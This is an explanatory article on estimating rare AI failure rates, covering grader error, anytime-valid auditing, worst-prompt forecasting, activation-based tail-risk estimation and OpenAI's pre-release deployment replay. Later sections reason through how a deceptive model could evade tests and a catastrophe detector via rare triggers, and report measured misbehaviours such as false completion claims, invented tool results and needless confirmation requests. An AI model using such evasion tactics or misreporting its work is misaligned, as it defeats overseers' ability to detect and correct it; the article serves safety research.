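This calculation assumes that the grader tends to miss the same failures every time. If its misses were random, a prompt that failed on all ten samples would escape notice only about once in 10 million times. But language models, which now do much of the grading, tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A panel of different models helps less than its size suggests. The nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families, but their errors on a language-inference task overlapped so much that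 the panel was worth about two independent graders.

The 80% is an estimate. If people supply 50 known failures and the grader catches 40, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 66% to 90%. At the lower end, the bound rises by half. The known failures also must come from outside the clean suite, perhaps from another model, and the grader may not mark both equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scored graders on an index that is 1 for perfect marking and 0 for guesswork. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another.

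Graders also raise false alarms, and these can swamp a rare failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 responses, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one real failure. If s is the share of failures that the grader catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the standard correction is

p = (share of responses flagged − f) / (s − f)

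The correction is useful only if testers know f very precisely. To measure it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the failure rate itself, they would need about a million harmless responses that people had checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends that error bars include uncertainty from both the grader and the test sample. For a failure this rare, those error bars would be too wide to be of much use.

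Having people read the 100 flagged responses usually takes much less work. It removes most of the false alarms but does not find failures the grader missed.

### Stopping, searching and retraining

A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts in a run. If the developer replaces the prompts after each failed run and reports only the first run with no failures, the model has about an even chance of passing within 14 runs. The published result would look the same as the one in the example.

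Stopping early is harmless if the testers report every failure. Suppose a gambler who doubts that a model's failure rate is 1% or more starts with £1 and stakes everything on each test being clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. Each clean test multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses all of it. If the failure rate is 1% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching £20, no matter when the betting stops. Reaching £20 takes 299 clean tests, the same number that the zero-failure formula gives.

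A gambler who keeps some money back can survive a failure. One such strategy, which bets on a failure rate of 0.5%, needs 595 clean tests to reach £20, plus about 138 more for each failure. Like the procedure of Li and colleagues, it stays valid whenever the testers stop, and the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1% never exceeds 5%. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid and the gambler's running total an e-process.

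Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extended this approach to testers who use each result to choose what to test next. These testers choose inputs on which they expect the model to do badly, so their results do not estimate the average failure rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether the model has a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use and on which the model's average score falls below a set threshold.

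The auditor places two kinds of bet. The first is against the claim that no failure mode exists, and it gains money whenever the model does worse on a suspect group than the threshold allows. If this bet reaches 20 times its stake, the auditor can report a failure mode with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The second is against the claim that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within m tests. If this bet reaches 20 times its stake, the model passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid procedure can pass a sound model before test m at most 5% of the time, since the auditor might still be learning where to look.

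In one experiment, an auditor tested a language-model system that extracted social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor did not know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor that knew where to look could find it in 15 to 25 tests.

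These small numbers apply to large weaknesses. The experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, and the threshold for the clinical notes was 83% accuracy. A company name that comes up in one conversation out of 1,000 would be too rare to count. Testers can set a lower minimum, but the auditor then needs a larger budget to have a fair chance. A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In the simulations, auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed models with planted weaknesses. A pass shows that a model has no failure mode only if the auditor would eventually have found one if it existed.

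Kaur suggests counting an adaptive search as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such searches succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful search then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would cut the odds as much if unsafe models failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. To measure the real success rate against unsafe models, testers have to run the search on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing so.

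Training on the tests can make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose a model fails five of the 1,000 prompts, the developer trains it on those five, and a second run is clean. A model that had learned only how to handle those five prompts would also pass. The 0.5% failure rate from the first run may still be the best estimate of how often the model will fail on new prompts. The developer needs new prompts, which should come from new sources. When Qiu first divided the mathematics problems into two sets, no template appeared in both, but most of the original questions in one set also appeared in the other at a different level of difficulty.

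Developers can also train a model on tests by accident, if the prompts are public and end up in its training data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The network includes public bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

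### Error bars and what to report

Current guidance on error bars mostly concerns tests of ability, where models get many items wrong. Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score, along with the number of questions and of groups they come from. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST released in February 2026, adds a type of regression model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST also wants evaluators to disclose their assumptions. A companion document on running and reporting automated benchmarks went out for public comment in January.

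The usual formulas for error bars don't work when there are no failures. They calculate the standard error from the variation in the results, so a run with no failures gets an error bar of zero width whether it has ten tests or 10,000. Correcting for groups of related questions does not help, because there is no variation within the groups either. Even when there are some failures, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are generally too narrow for suites with fewer than a few hundred items. An exact bound based on the number of independent prompts avoids both problems.

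In its guidance, the international network also asks evaluators to use diverse items, check automated graders against human judgement, and document changes to the test procedure. The guidance doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, which is what alignment tests measure, or explain how to interpret results.

The table lists what readers need in order to recompute the bound for a clean suite, with possible entries for the example.

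| What to report | Example | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, samples per prompt, and failures counted by prompt and by response | 1,000 prompts, ten samples each, no failures | 0.3%, counting prompts |
| Correlation between samples, and its source | 0.5, from an earlier version of the model | 0.17%, if the estimate carries over |
| Templates and generating models | 100 templates, ten prompts each | 3%, if all prompts from a template pass or fail together |
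| Known failures that the grader caught | 40 of 50 | 1.25 times higher, or 1.5 times at the low end of the grader's range |
| Flagged responses that people cleared | None | Each one cleared by mistake is a missed failure |
| Stopping rule and earlier runs | Size fixed in advance, no earlier runs | No valid bound if failed runs are left out |
| Use of the prompts in training | None | Prompts used in training do not count |

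A cautious reader of this report would count templates and assume the worst plausible grader, which gives a bound of about 4.5%, or 150 times the original 0.03%. Few readers of actual reports could do this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact figures for the harmful cases and the total. None of the nine gave the information about related items needed to adjust the bound.

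## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Even with complete reporting, n clean tests cannot rule out failure rates much below 3/n. To learn about rarer failures without running many more tests, a developer has to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. Researchers have tried measuring how close each prompt comes to producing a failure and extrapolating to untested prompts. They have also tried estimating the failure rate from the model's internal calculations, which could in principle work even when nobody can find a prompt that makes the model fail.

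### Forecasting the worst prompt

Suppose one prompt produces a failure once in 100 samples and another once in a trillion. The model will probably pass a single test on either prompt, but their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of 10 billion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such differences to forecast failures in sets of prompts hundreds of times larger than the ones they had tested.

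A probability of one in a trillion is too small to measure by sampling. But a language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular sentence gives the chance that the model will answer a prompt with that sentence, however small that chance is. This takes a single pass through the model.

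The forecast starts from the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred test prompts. The researchers convert each elicitation probability, q, into a score:

s = −ln(−ln q)

The score rises with q. They take the ten highest scores and, for each one, the share of test prompts that score at least that high. Then they fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b

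The slope, a, is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. In a set of n prompts, the worst one should have roughly the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

s = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast, q = e^(−e^(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and the line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers expected elicitation probabilities to follow this shape by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink as training continues. They had no proof of this, but they checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts.

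If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−12, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−9. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −12 to −9. Shrinking it by a quarter twice more gives about 10^−5 for the worst prompt in 100,000, even though the highest probability among the 1,000 test prompts was only about 10^−9.

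### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers calculated how likely four Claude models were to respond to each prompt with a particular harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

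The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% came within a factor of ten with 900 test prompts and a larger set of 90,000.

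A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were too low 34% of the time. When the researchers instead fitted a bell curve to all the scores, the forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and their average error was a factor of about 250. Most prompts are nowhere near producing a failure, so a curve that fits them well can be badly wrong about the few that are close.

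The worst prompt is not the only thing a developer might want to forecast. If each of n prompts gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, it is 63%. When the researchers forecast this chance from 1,000 test prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

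A second experiment tested for misaligned actions. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 107 questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then asked the same model these questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as giving legal or medical information. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

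Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Developers would most need forecasts in these cases. The researchers also forecast how common system prompts that did make it more likely would be in the larger set, and for these questions they were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Anthropic warns that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

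Most real failures could be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of them. The researchers therefore also sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 or 500 for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In some cases, the worst prompt in the test set produced the keyword less than half the time, while the worst in the larger set produced it more than half the time. The forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of these cases. But sampling can still miss rare failures. If every response is clean, every measured elicitation probability is zero, so there are not ten usable scores to fit.

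The researchers could check their forecasts only because the larger sets were small enough to test. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts because this needs only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude, and their experiments covered at most three. Butler and Finelli's reliability curves for flight software had the same weakness on a larger scale. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts resemble real traffic, which a developer can try to ensure by drawing them from past conversations.

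### Learning from failures already found

When testers have seen some failures, they can use the pattern of those failures to estimate what further testing would find. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of prompts that will produce at least one failure if each prompt gets N responses. They assume that elicitation probabilities vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Kaur's beta-binomial model of repeated samples rests on the same assumption. When N is large, the share of prompts with at least one failure is approximately

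1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers other than integers. The term in square brackets does not depend on N, so it cancels when testers compare a small number of responses per prompt, n, with a larger number, N:

share still clean after N = share still clean after n × (n / N)^α

If 40% of prompts are still clean after 100 responses each, and α is 0.4, about 16% will still be clean after 1,000.

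Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, using 100 responses per request to forecast the result of 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes a prompt with no failures in 100 responses can never fail.

Failures were common in all of these tests. After 1,000 responses, between 72% and 100% of the requests had produced at least one failure. The method can't give a useful forecast when testing finds no failures, because the best-fitting curve then puts every elicitation probability at zero, which implies that the model will never fail. A developer could take α from an earlier model, but would need some reason to think that the new model's failures follow the same pattern.

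Kim and colleagues, who found that a single fraction caused most of one model's errors on a juggling problem, used such patterns to make testing cheaper. They begin by filling in a template's names and numbers at random and noting which values appear in the failures. They then make those values more likely, generate a new batch of prompts, and repeat this ten times. The final batches contain far more failures than ordinary prompts would, so each failure has to count for less:

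estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the test fails, 0 if not) × P(x) / Q(x)

Importance sampling draws test prompts from a skewed distribution that makes failures more common, then weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of prompt x under the original distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the skewed one. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain company comes up, which happens in one conversation out of 1,000. If testers mention the company in half of their tests, half of the tests fail. Each failure counts as 1/1,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/500, so the estimated failure rate is 1/2 × 1/500, which is the correct rate, 1 in 1,000. A hundred tests are enough for a good estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would need many thousands.

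In the best case, the method of Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision. The typical reduction was about threefold, and in a few cases there was none. The best case involved one template and one model, with failures defined as wrong majority votes over 16 answers. Voting removes most random errors, so those that remain tend to come from a few difficult inputs. With four answers per vote, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared.

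Even so, the method can reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. But the search needs at least one failure to start from. When a million samples produced no failures, Kim and colleagues could report only the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate, 5.3 in a million at their chosen confidence level.

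### Why a sharp trigger gives no warning

In the company example, testers could save so many tests only because they already knew about the company. If testers don't know about a trigger, it may not affect any of these calculations.

In the earlier example, the scores on 1,000 test prompts led to a forecast that the worst prompt in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of 10^−5. If the model also fails every time a certain company comes up, and this happens on average once in 100,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that none of the test prompts mentions the company. The scores are then the same as they would be without the trigger, so the forecast is still 10^−5. But there is a 63% chance that the company comes up at least once in the larger set, which would make the highest elicitation probability 1.

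The ten highest scores come from prompts that bring the model slightly closer to failure for ordinary reasons, and the line through them describes how often those reasons combine. More precise scores would not help predict failures from a separate mechanism that none of the prompts activates, because the line has no information about it. Extreme value theory applies far enough into the tail, but nobody can tell from the data whether the test set has reached that far.

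A less precise trigger would be easier to detect. If the model also became a little more likely to fail when someone mentioned the company's products or its competitors, some test prompts would score higher than expected, and the forecast would rise. Extrapolation can therefore work for failures that have near misses. A failure may have no near misses if somebody has trained the model to respond only to an exact phrase, or if a deceptive model misbehaves only when it sees a particular sign that it is in real use.

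Importance sampling has similar difficulties. Kim and colleagues' search can move towards a trigger only after it has produced a failure. Some other searches follow smaller changes in the model's output, but they still need prompts that move the output partway towards the failure.

### Estimating without finding a failure

Researchers might avoid this problem if they could estimate a failure's probability without producing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) proposes a way to do this for catastrophes, which it defines as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. The paper's example is an AI engineering assistant that might one day suggest a plan for a doomsday device.

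The proposal requires a catastrophe detector, a program that examines what the model does and outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. If the detector is also a neural network, the model and the detector together form one larger network whose output is 0 or 1. The task is to estimate how often this larger network outputs 1 on inputs from a given distribution.

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Ordinary testing computes the activations for one input at a time. The Alignment Research Center would instead describe the activations for all the inputs at once, for instance with a bell curve that records their averages and correlations, and work out how each layer changes this description. The description of the last layer then includes a probability that the output is 1.

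This method can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if 20 features of a plan are all unusually strong, and each is that strong for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

As with the separately written versions of a program, the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The center gives an example where this assumption fails completely. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. In the real network they always agree, but a layer-by-layer estimate that cannot follow the calculation treats them as independent coin tosses and gives a 50% chance of agreement. The center considers the method fundamentally flawed, for this reason among others,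 and presents it mainly to show what a better method would have to do.

### Experiments on small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton, two of the center's researchers, compared several estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model picking a particular token as the most likely continuation of a random string, such as a jumble of English words or pieces of computer code. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each kind of text. They then limited each method to computation equivalent to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these events to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

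Two of the methods used importance sampling, which changes the input tokens to make the target token more likely and then corrects for the change. Two others used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or outputs and uses it to estimate how often the target would rank first. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

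Importance sampling did best on average, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a probability of 2^−256.

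By July 2026, the ranking had changed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models, kinds of text and range of probabilities, but added a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. It scores each set by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice, and keeps the top 40%. The lowest score among these becomes the cut-off. The method copies the remaining sets until there are 2,000 again, then changes the copies in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a score below the cut-off. The steps also favour activations that are plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. The process repeats with a higher cut-off each round until the target is the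 first choice. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each round. At 40% per round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion.

The table shows each method's average loss. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, and an estimate that is too high by some factor has about the same loss as one that is too low by that factor.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
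|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Importance sampling, treating each token separately | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, allowing for combinations of tokens | 456 | 453 | 380 |

Importance sampling now did worst, partly because of the scoring. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error could not handle zeros, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who does not know the true probability cannot make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates. They also corrected an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

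The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest events. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, it beat multilevel splitting on all three models. A developer who fears a catastrophe more than a false alarm might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, which is also several hundred times faster.

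Neither method gives precise answers. With multilevel splitting, the standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the text. Repeated runs on the same token gave nearly the same answer, so a developer could not detect such errors by comparing runs.

Much of the error came from the assumed distribution of activations. On strings of random hexadecimal digits, the hardest kind of text, assuming a bell curve made 11 of 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A distribution that allows more extreme values reduced this to one of 12. Like the forecasts of the worst prompt, these estimates depend on an assumption about the tail, and a developer would not have 4.3 billion runs to check it against.

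All of these results concern single tokens and random strings, whereas a plan to deceive someone takes many tokens and often many steps. Parulekar and Liu mention 2026 research on whole responses by Angell and colleagues, who push a model's activations towards harmful behaviour, sample from the altered model, and reweight the responses to estimate how often the original would produce a harmful one. This method measures a small elicitation probability with less computation, but the altered model still has to produce the failure. Other 2026 work, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, comes closer to what the Alignment Research Center proposed. Their method outperformed sampling without using any samples, but in untrained networks with random weights.

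### Would a deceptive model give itself away?

The Alignment Research Center wants such methods partly to help detect deceptive models. It argues that even a deceptive model that is extremely good at telling tests from real use will probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and attempt a catastrophe. These mistakes may be too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests, but they still make catastrophe more probable on test inputs than it would be with an honest model.

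A deceptive model could be far more likely than an honest one to produce a catastrophic plan during a test. Suppose a deceptive model makes this mistake once in a trillion tests. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so an honest model is very unlikely to produce one by accident. If its probability of doing so is 10^−40, the two probabilities differ by 28 orders of magnitude, and we could still tell the models apart using an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion.

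This works only if the deceptive model sometimes mistakes a test for real use and misbehaves where an estimate can detect it. If it mistakes real use for a test, it behaves well and only misses an opportunity to misbehave. A model can make the first mistake less often by making the second more often. Suppose it misbehaves only when it sees a sign that appears in one out of 1,000 real conversations and one out of a trillion tests. It passes up 99.9% of its opportunities, but with a million conversations a day, it still has about 1,000 a day. The estimate then has to detect a probability of one in a trillion, which is 1,000 times smaller than the smallest in the experiments on small models.

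A model could also wait to misbehave until it sees a sign that testers cannot produce. One of the Alignment Research Center's examples is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve later. If the testers' distribution never includes the solution, the probability of catastrophe on that distribution can be as low as an honest model's. The Center accepts that its argument fails in this case.

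Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. That makes the probability of catastrophe greater than zero, but not necessarily large enough to be useful. If the sign is a particular 256-bit code and the distribution produces codes at random, the probability of producing the right one is about 10^−77. In the example above, an honest model causes a catastrophe by accident far more often than that. The center hopes that an estimate could eventually use all the information the model has about the inputs it will receive, but has no method for this yet.

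So a deceptive model need not have a detectable excess of failures. It will have one if it relies on signs of real use that tests sometimes contain by chance, such as a realistic file system or a believable customer. A model trained on ordinary text might well rely on such signs, but the argument does not show that it must.

Some dangerous models would not need to recognise tests to pass them. The center notes that a model could misbehave at random, rarely enough to pass every test but often enough to matter in use. If it caused one catastrophe in 10 billion interactions, it would pass a million tests 99.99% of the time. With a billion interactions a day, the first catastrophe would come after about ten days on average. A good estimate of the failure rate could still expose this model, even though it never mistakes real use for a test or a test for real use.

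The argument is also much weaker for less serious misbehaviour. Honest models sometimes report a task as finished when it is not. If they do this once in 1,000 tasks, a deceptive model that adds one deliberate false report per billion tasks cannot be identified from its total failure rate. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident.

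### The catastrophe detector

Someone still has to turn that definition into a detector, and the Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build one that is good enough. Its starting point is a weaker model that people trust. This model would get more time than the stronger one, and could question it about each part of a plan and run experiments to check the answers. It would also flag anything it did not understand.

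The detector does not have to be very good at recognising catastrophes. If it recognises only one in a million, the deceptive model's estimated probability falls from 10^−12 to 10^−18, which is still far above 10^−40. But some catastrophic plans may be too advanced for the weaker model to recognise at all. A deceptive model can choose one of those plans every time to avoid detection, and its estimated probability of catastrophe will then be no higher than an honest model's.

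False alarms have to be extremely rare. If the detector wrongly flags an honest model's harmless plan as a catastrophe once in a billion inputs, the model's estimated probability of catastrophe is 10^−9. That is 1,000 times higher than the probability of a deliberate catastrophe in the example, so the estimates can no longer separate the two models. Such errors could easily happen, since small changes to a picture can make an image classifier assign it almost any label.

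The center hopes to improve the detector by examining why a plan looked harmless. A plan may look harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way, and the model's calculations in these two cases might differ in ways that researchers could learn to recognise. In 2024, the center was not prioritising this work, because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail than the detector.

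## Replaying real conversations before release

A model's failure rate on random strings is a poor guide to how often it will fail with customers. A company with a popular model has a better source of inputs in the millions its users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used old conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave. After the release, they compared the forecasts with what the model did.

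### How the replay works

The researchers start with a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. If a user asked for a spreadsheet formula, got one that didn't work and complained, the new model sees the whole exchange and answers the complaint. Another language model grades each reply. The share of replies containing a given misbehaviour is its forecast rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader checks a sample of its real conversations.

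The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series releases from between August 2025 and March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and around 200,000 with each of the other three. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly and conversations with attached files, so "real use" here means only some ChatGPT conversations.

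They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI prohibits or handles with special care, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include the model claiming to have finished work it has not, inventing search results, and stating in its reasoning that it is being tested.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they improved the replay software and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team saw the results.

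The researchers also tried two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The company already relies on these for release decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The other method assumed that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 20 categories and three forecast releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

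Much of that correlation comes from common misbehaviours staying common from one model to the next. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a method can rank the misbehaviours roughly correctly without any information about the new model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, its rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the replay forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

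The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
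| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer may care most about whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers looked at cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that the challenging prompts also cover, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay was right 84% of the time.

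Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods disagreed in five of them, and replay was right each time. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, that would happen by chance once in 32 times. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content. None of the four models had produced extremist replies to the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not show any change. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 with the later models, an overall increase of more than thirtyfold.

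The comparison with unchanged rates went less well. The researchers had predicted that replay would win, and scored each forecast with

loss = −[actual rate × ln(forecast) + (1 − actual rate) × ln(1 − forecast)]

This loss is lowest when the forecast equals the actual rate. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the prediction failed. Replay had the lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, and the old rate is hard to improve on as a forecast when little changes.

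The average loss depended heavily on a few common misbehaviours. Being wrong by a factor of 2.5 about made-up facts added more to replay's average loss than being wrong by a factor of 21 about the browser. Without made-up facts, replay would have had the lower average loss. It also had the lower average loss in the registered analysis, though not by a significant margin, because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers found this mistake after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, which made their own method look worse. They also corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look too bad. Replay still gave better estimates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

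The figures of 92% and 8 out of 11 also cover only rates that changed, and the developer can't know before release which rates those will be. The developer can see which forecasts differ from the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction. The other three rose when replay had forecast a fall, and wrongly forecasting an improvement is the worse mistake for a release decision. The researchers judged direction by comparing a replay of each model, which cancels errors common to both.

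Replay can also reveal a misbehaviour that the previous model never showed, which assuming unchanged rates cannot do. These scores don't measure that advantage.

### The browser miss

The last row of the table shows what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At a million replies a day, that would be 352 cases a day instead of the expected 17.

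Chance cannot explain an error this large. In 200,000 replayed conversations, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, whereas the forecast corresponds to three.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were the ones the model had received in real use, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the testing environment. They also compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same environment, so the difference between them had to come from the traffic, meaning the mix of conversations and the older model's replies within them.

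The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can also cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

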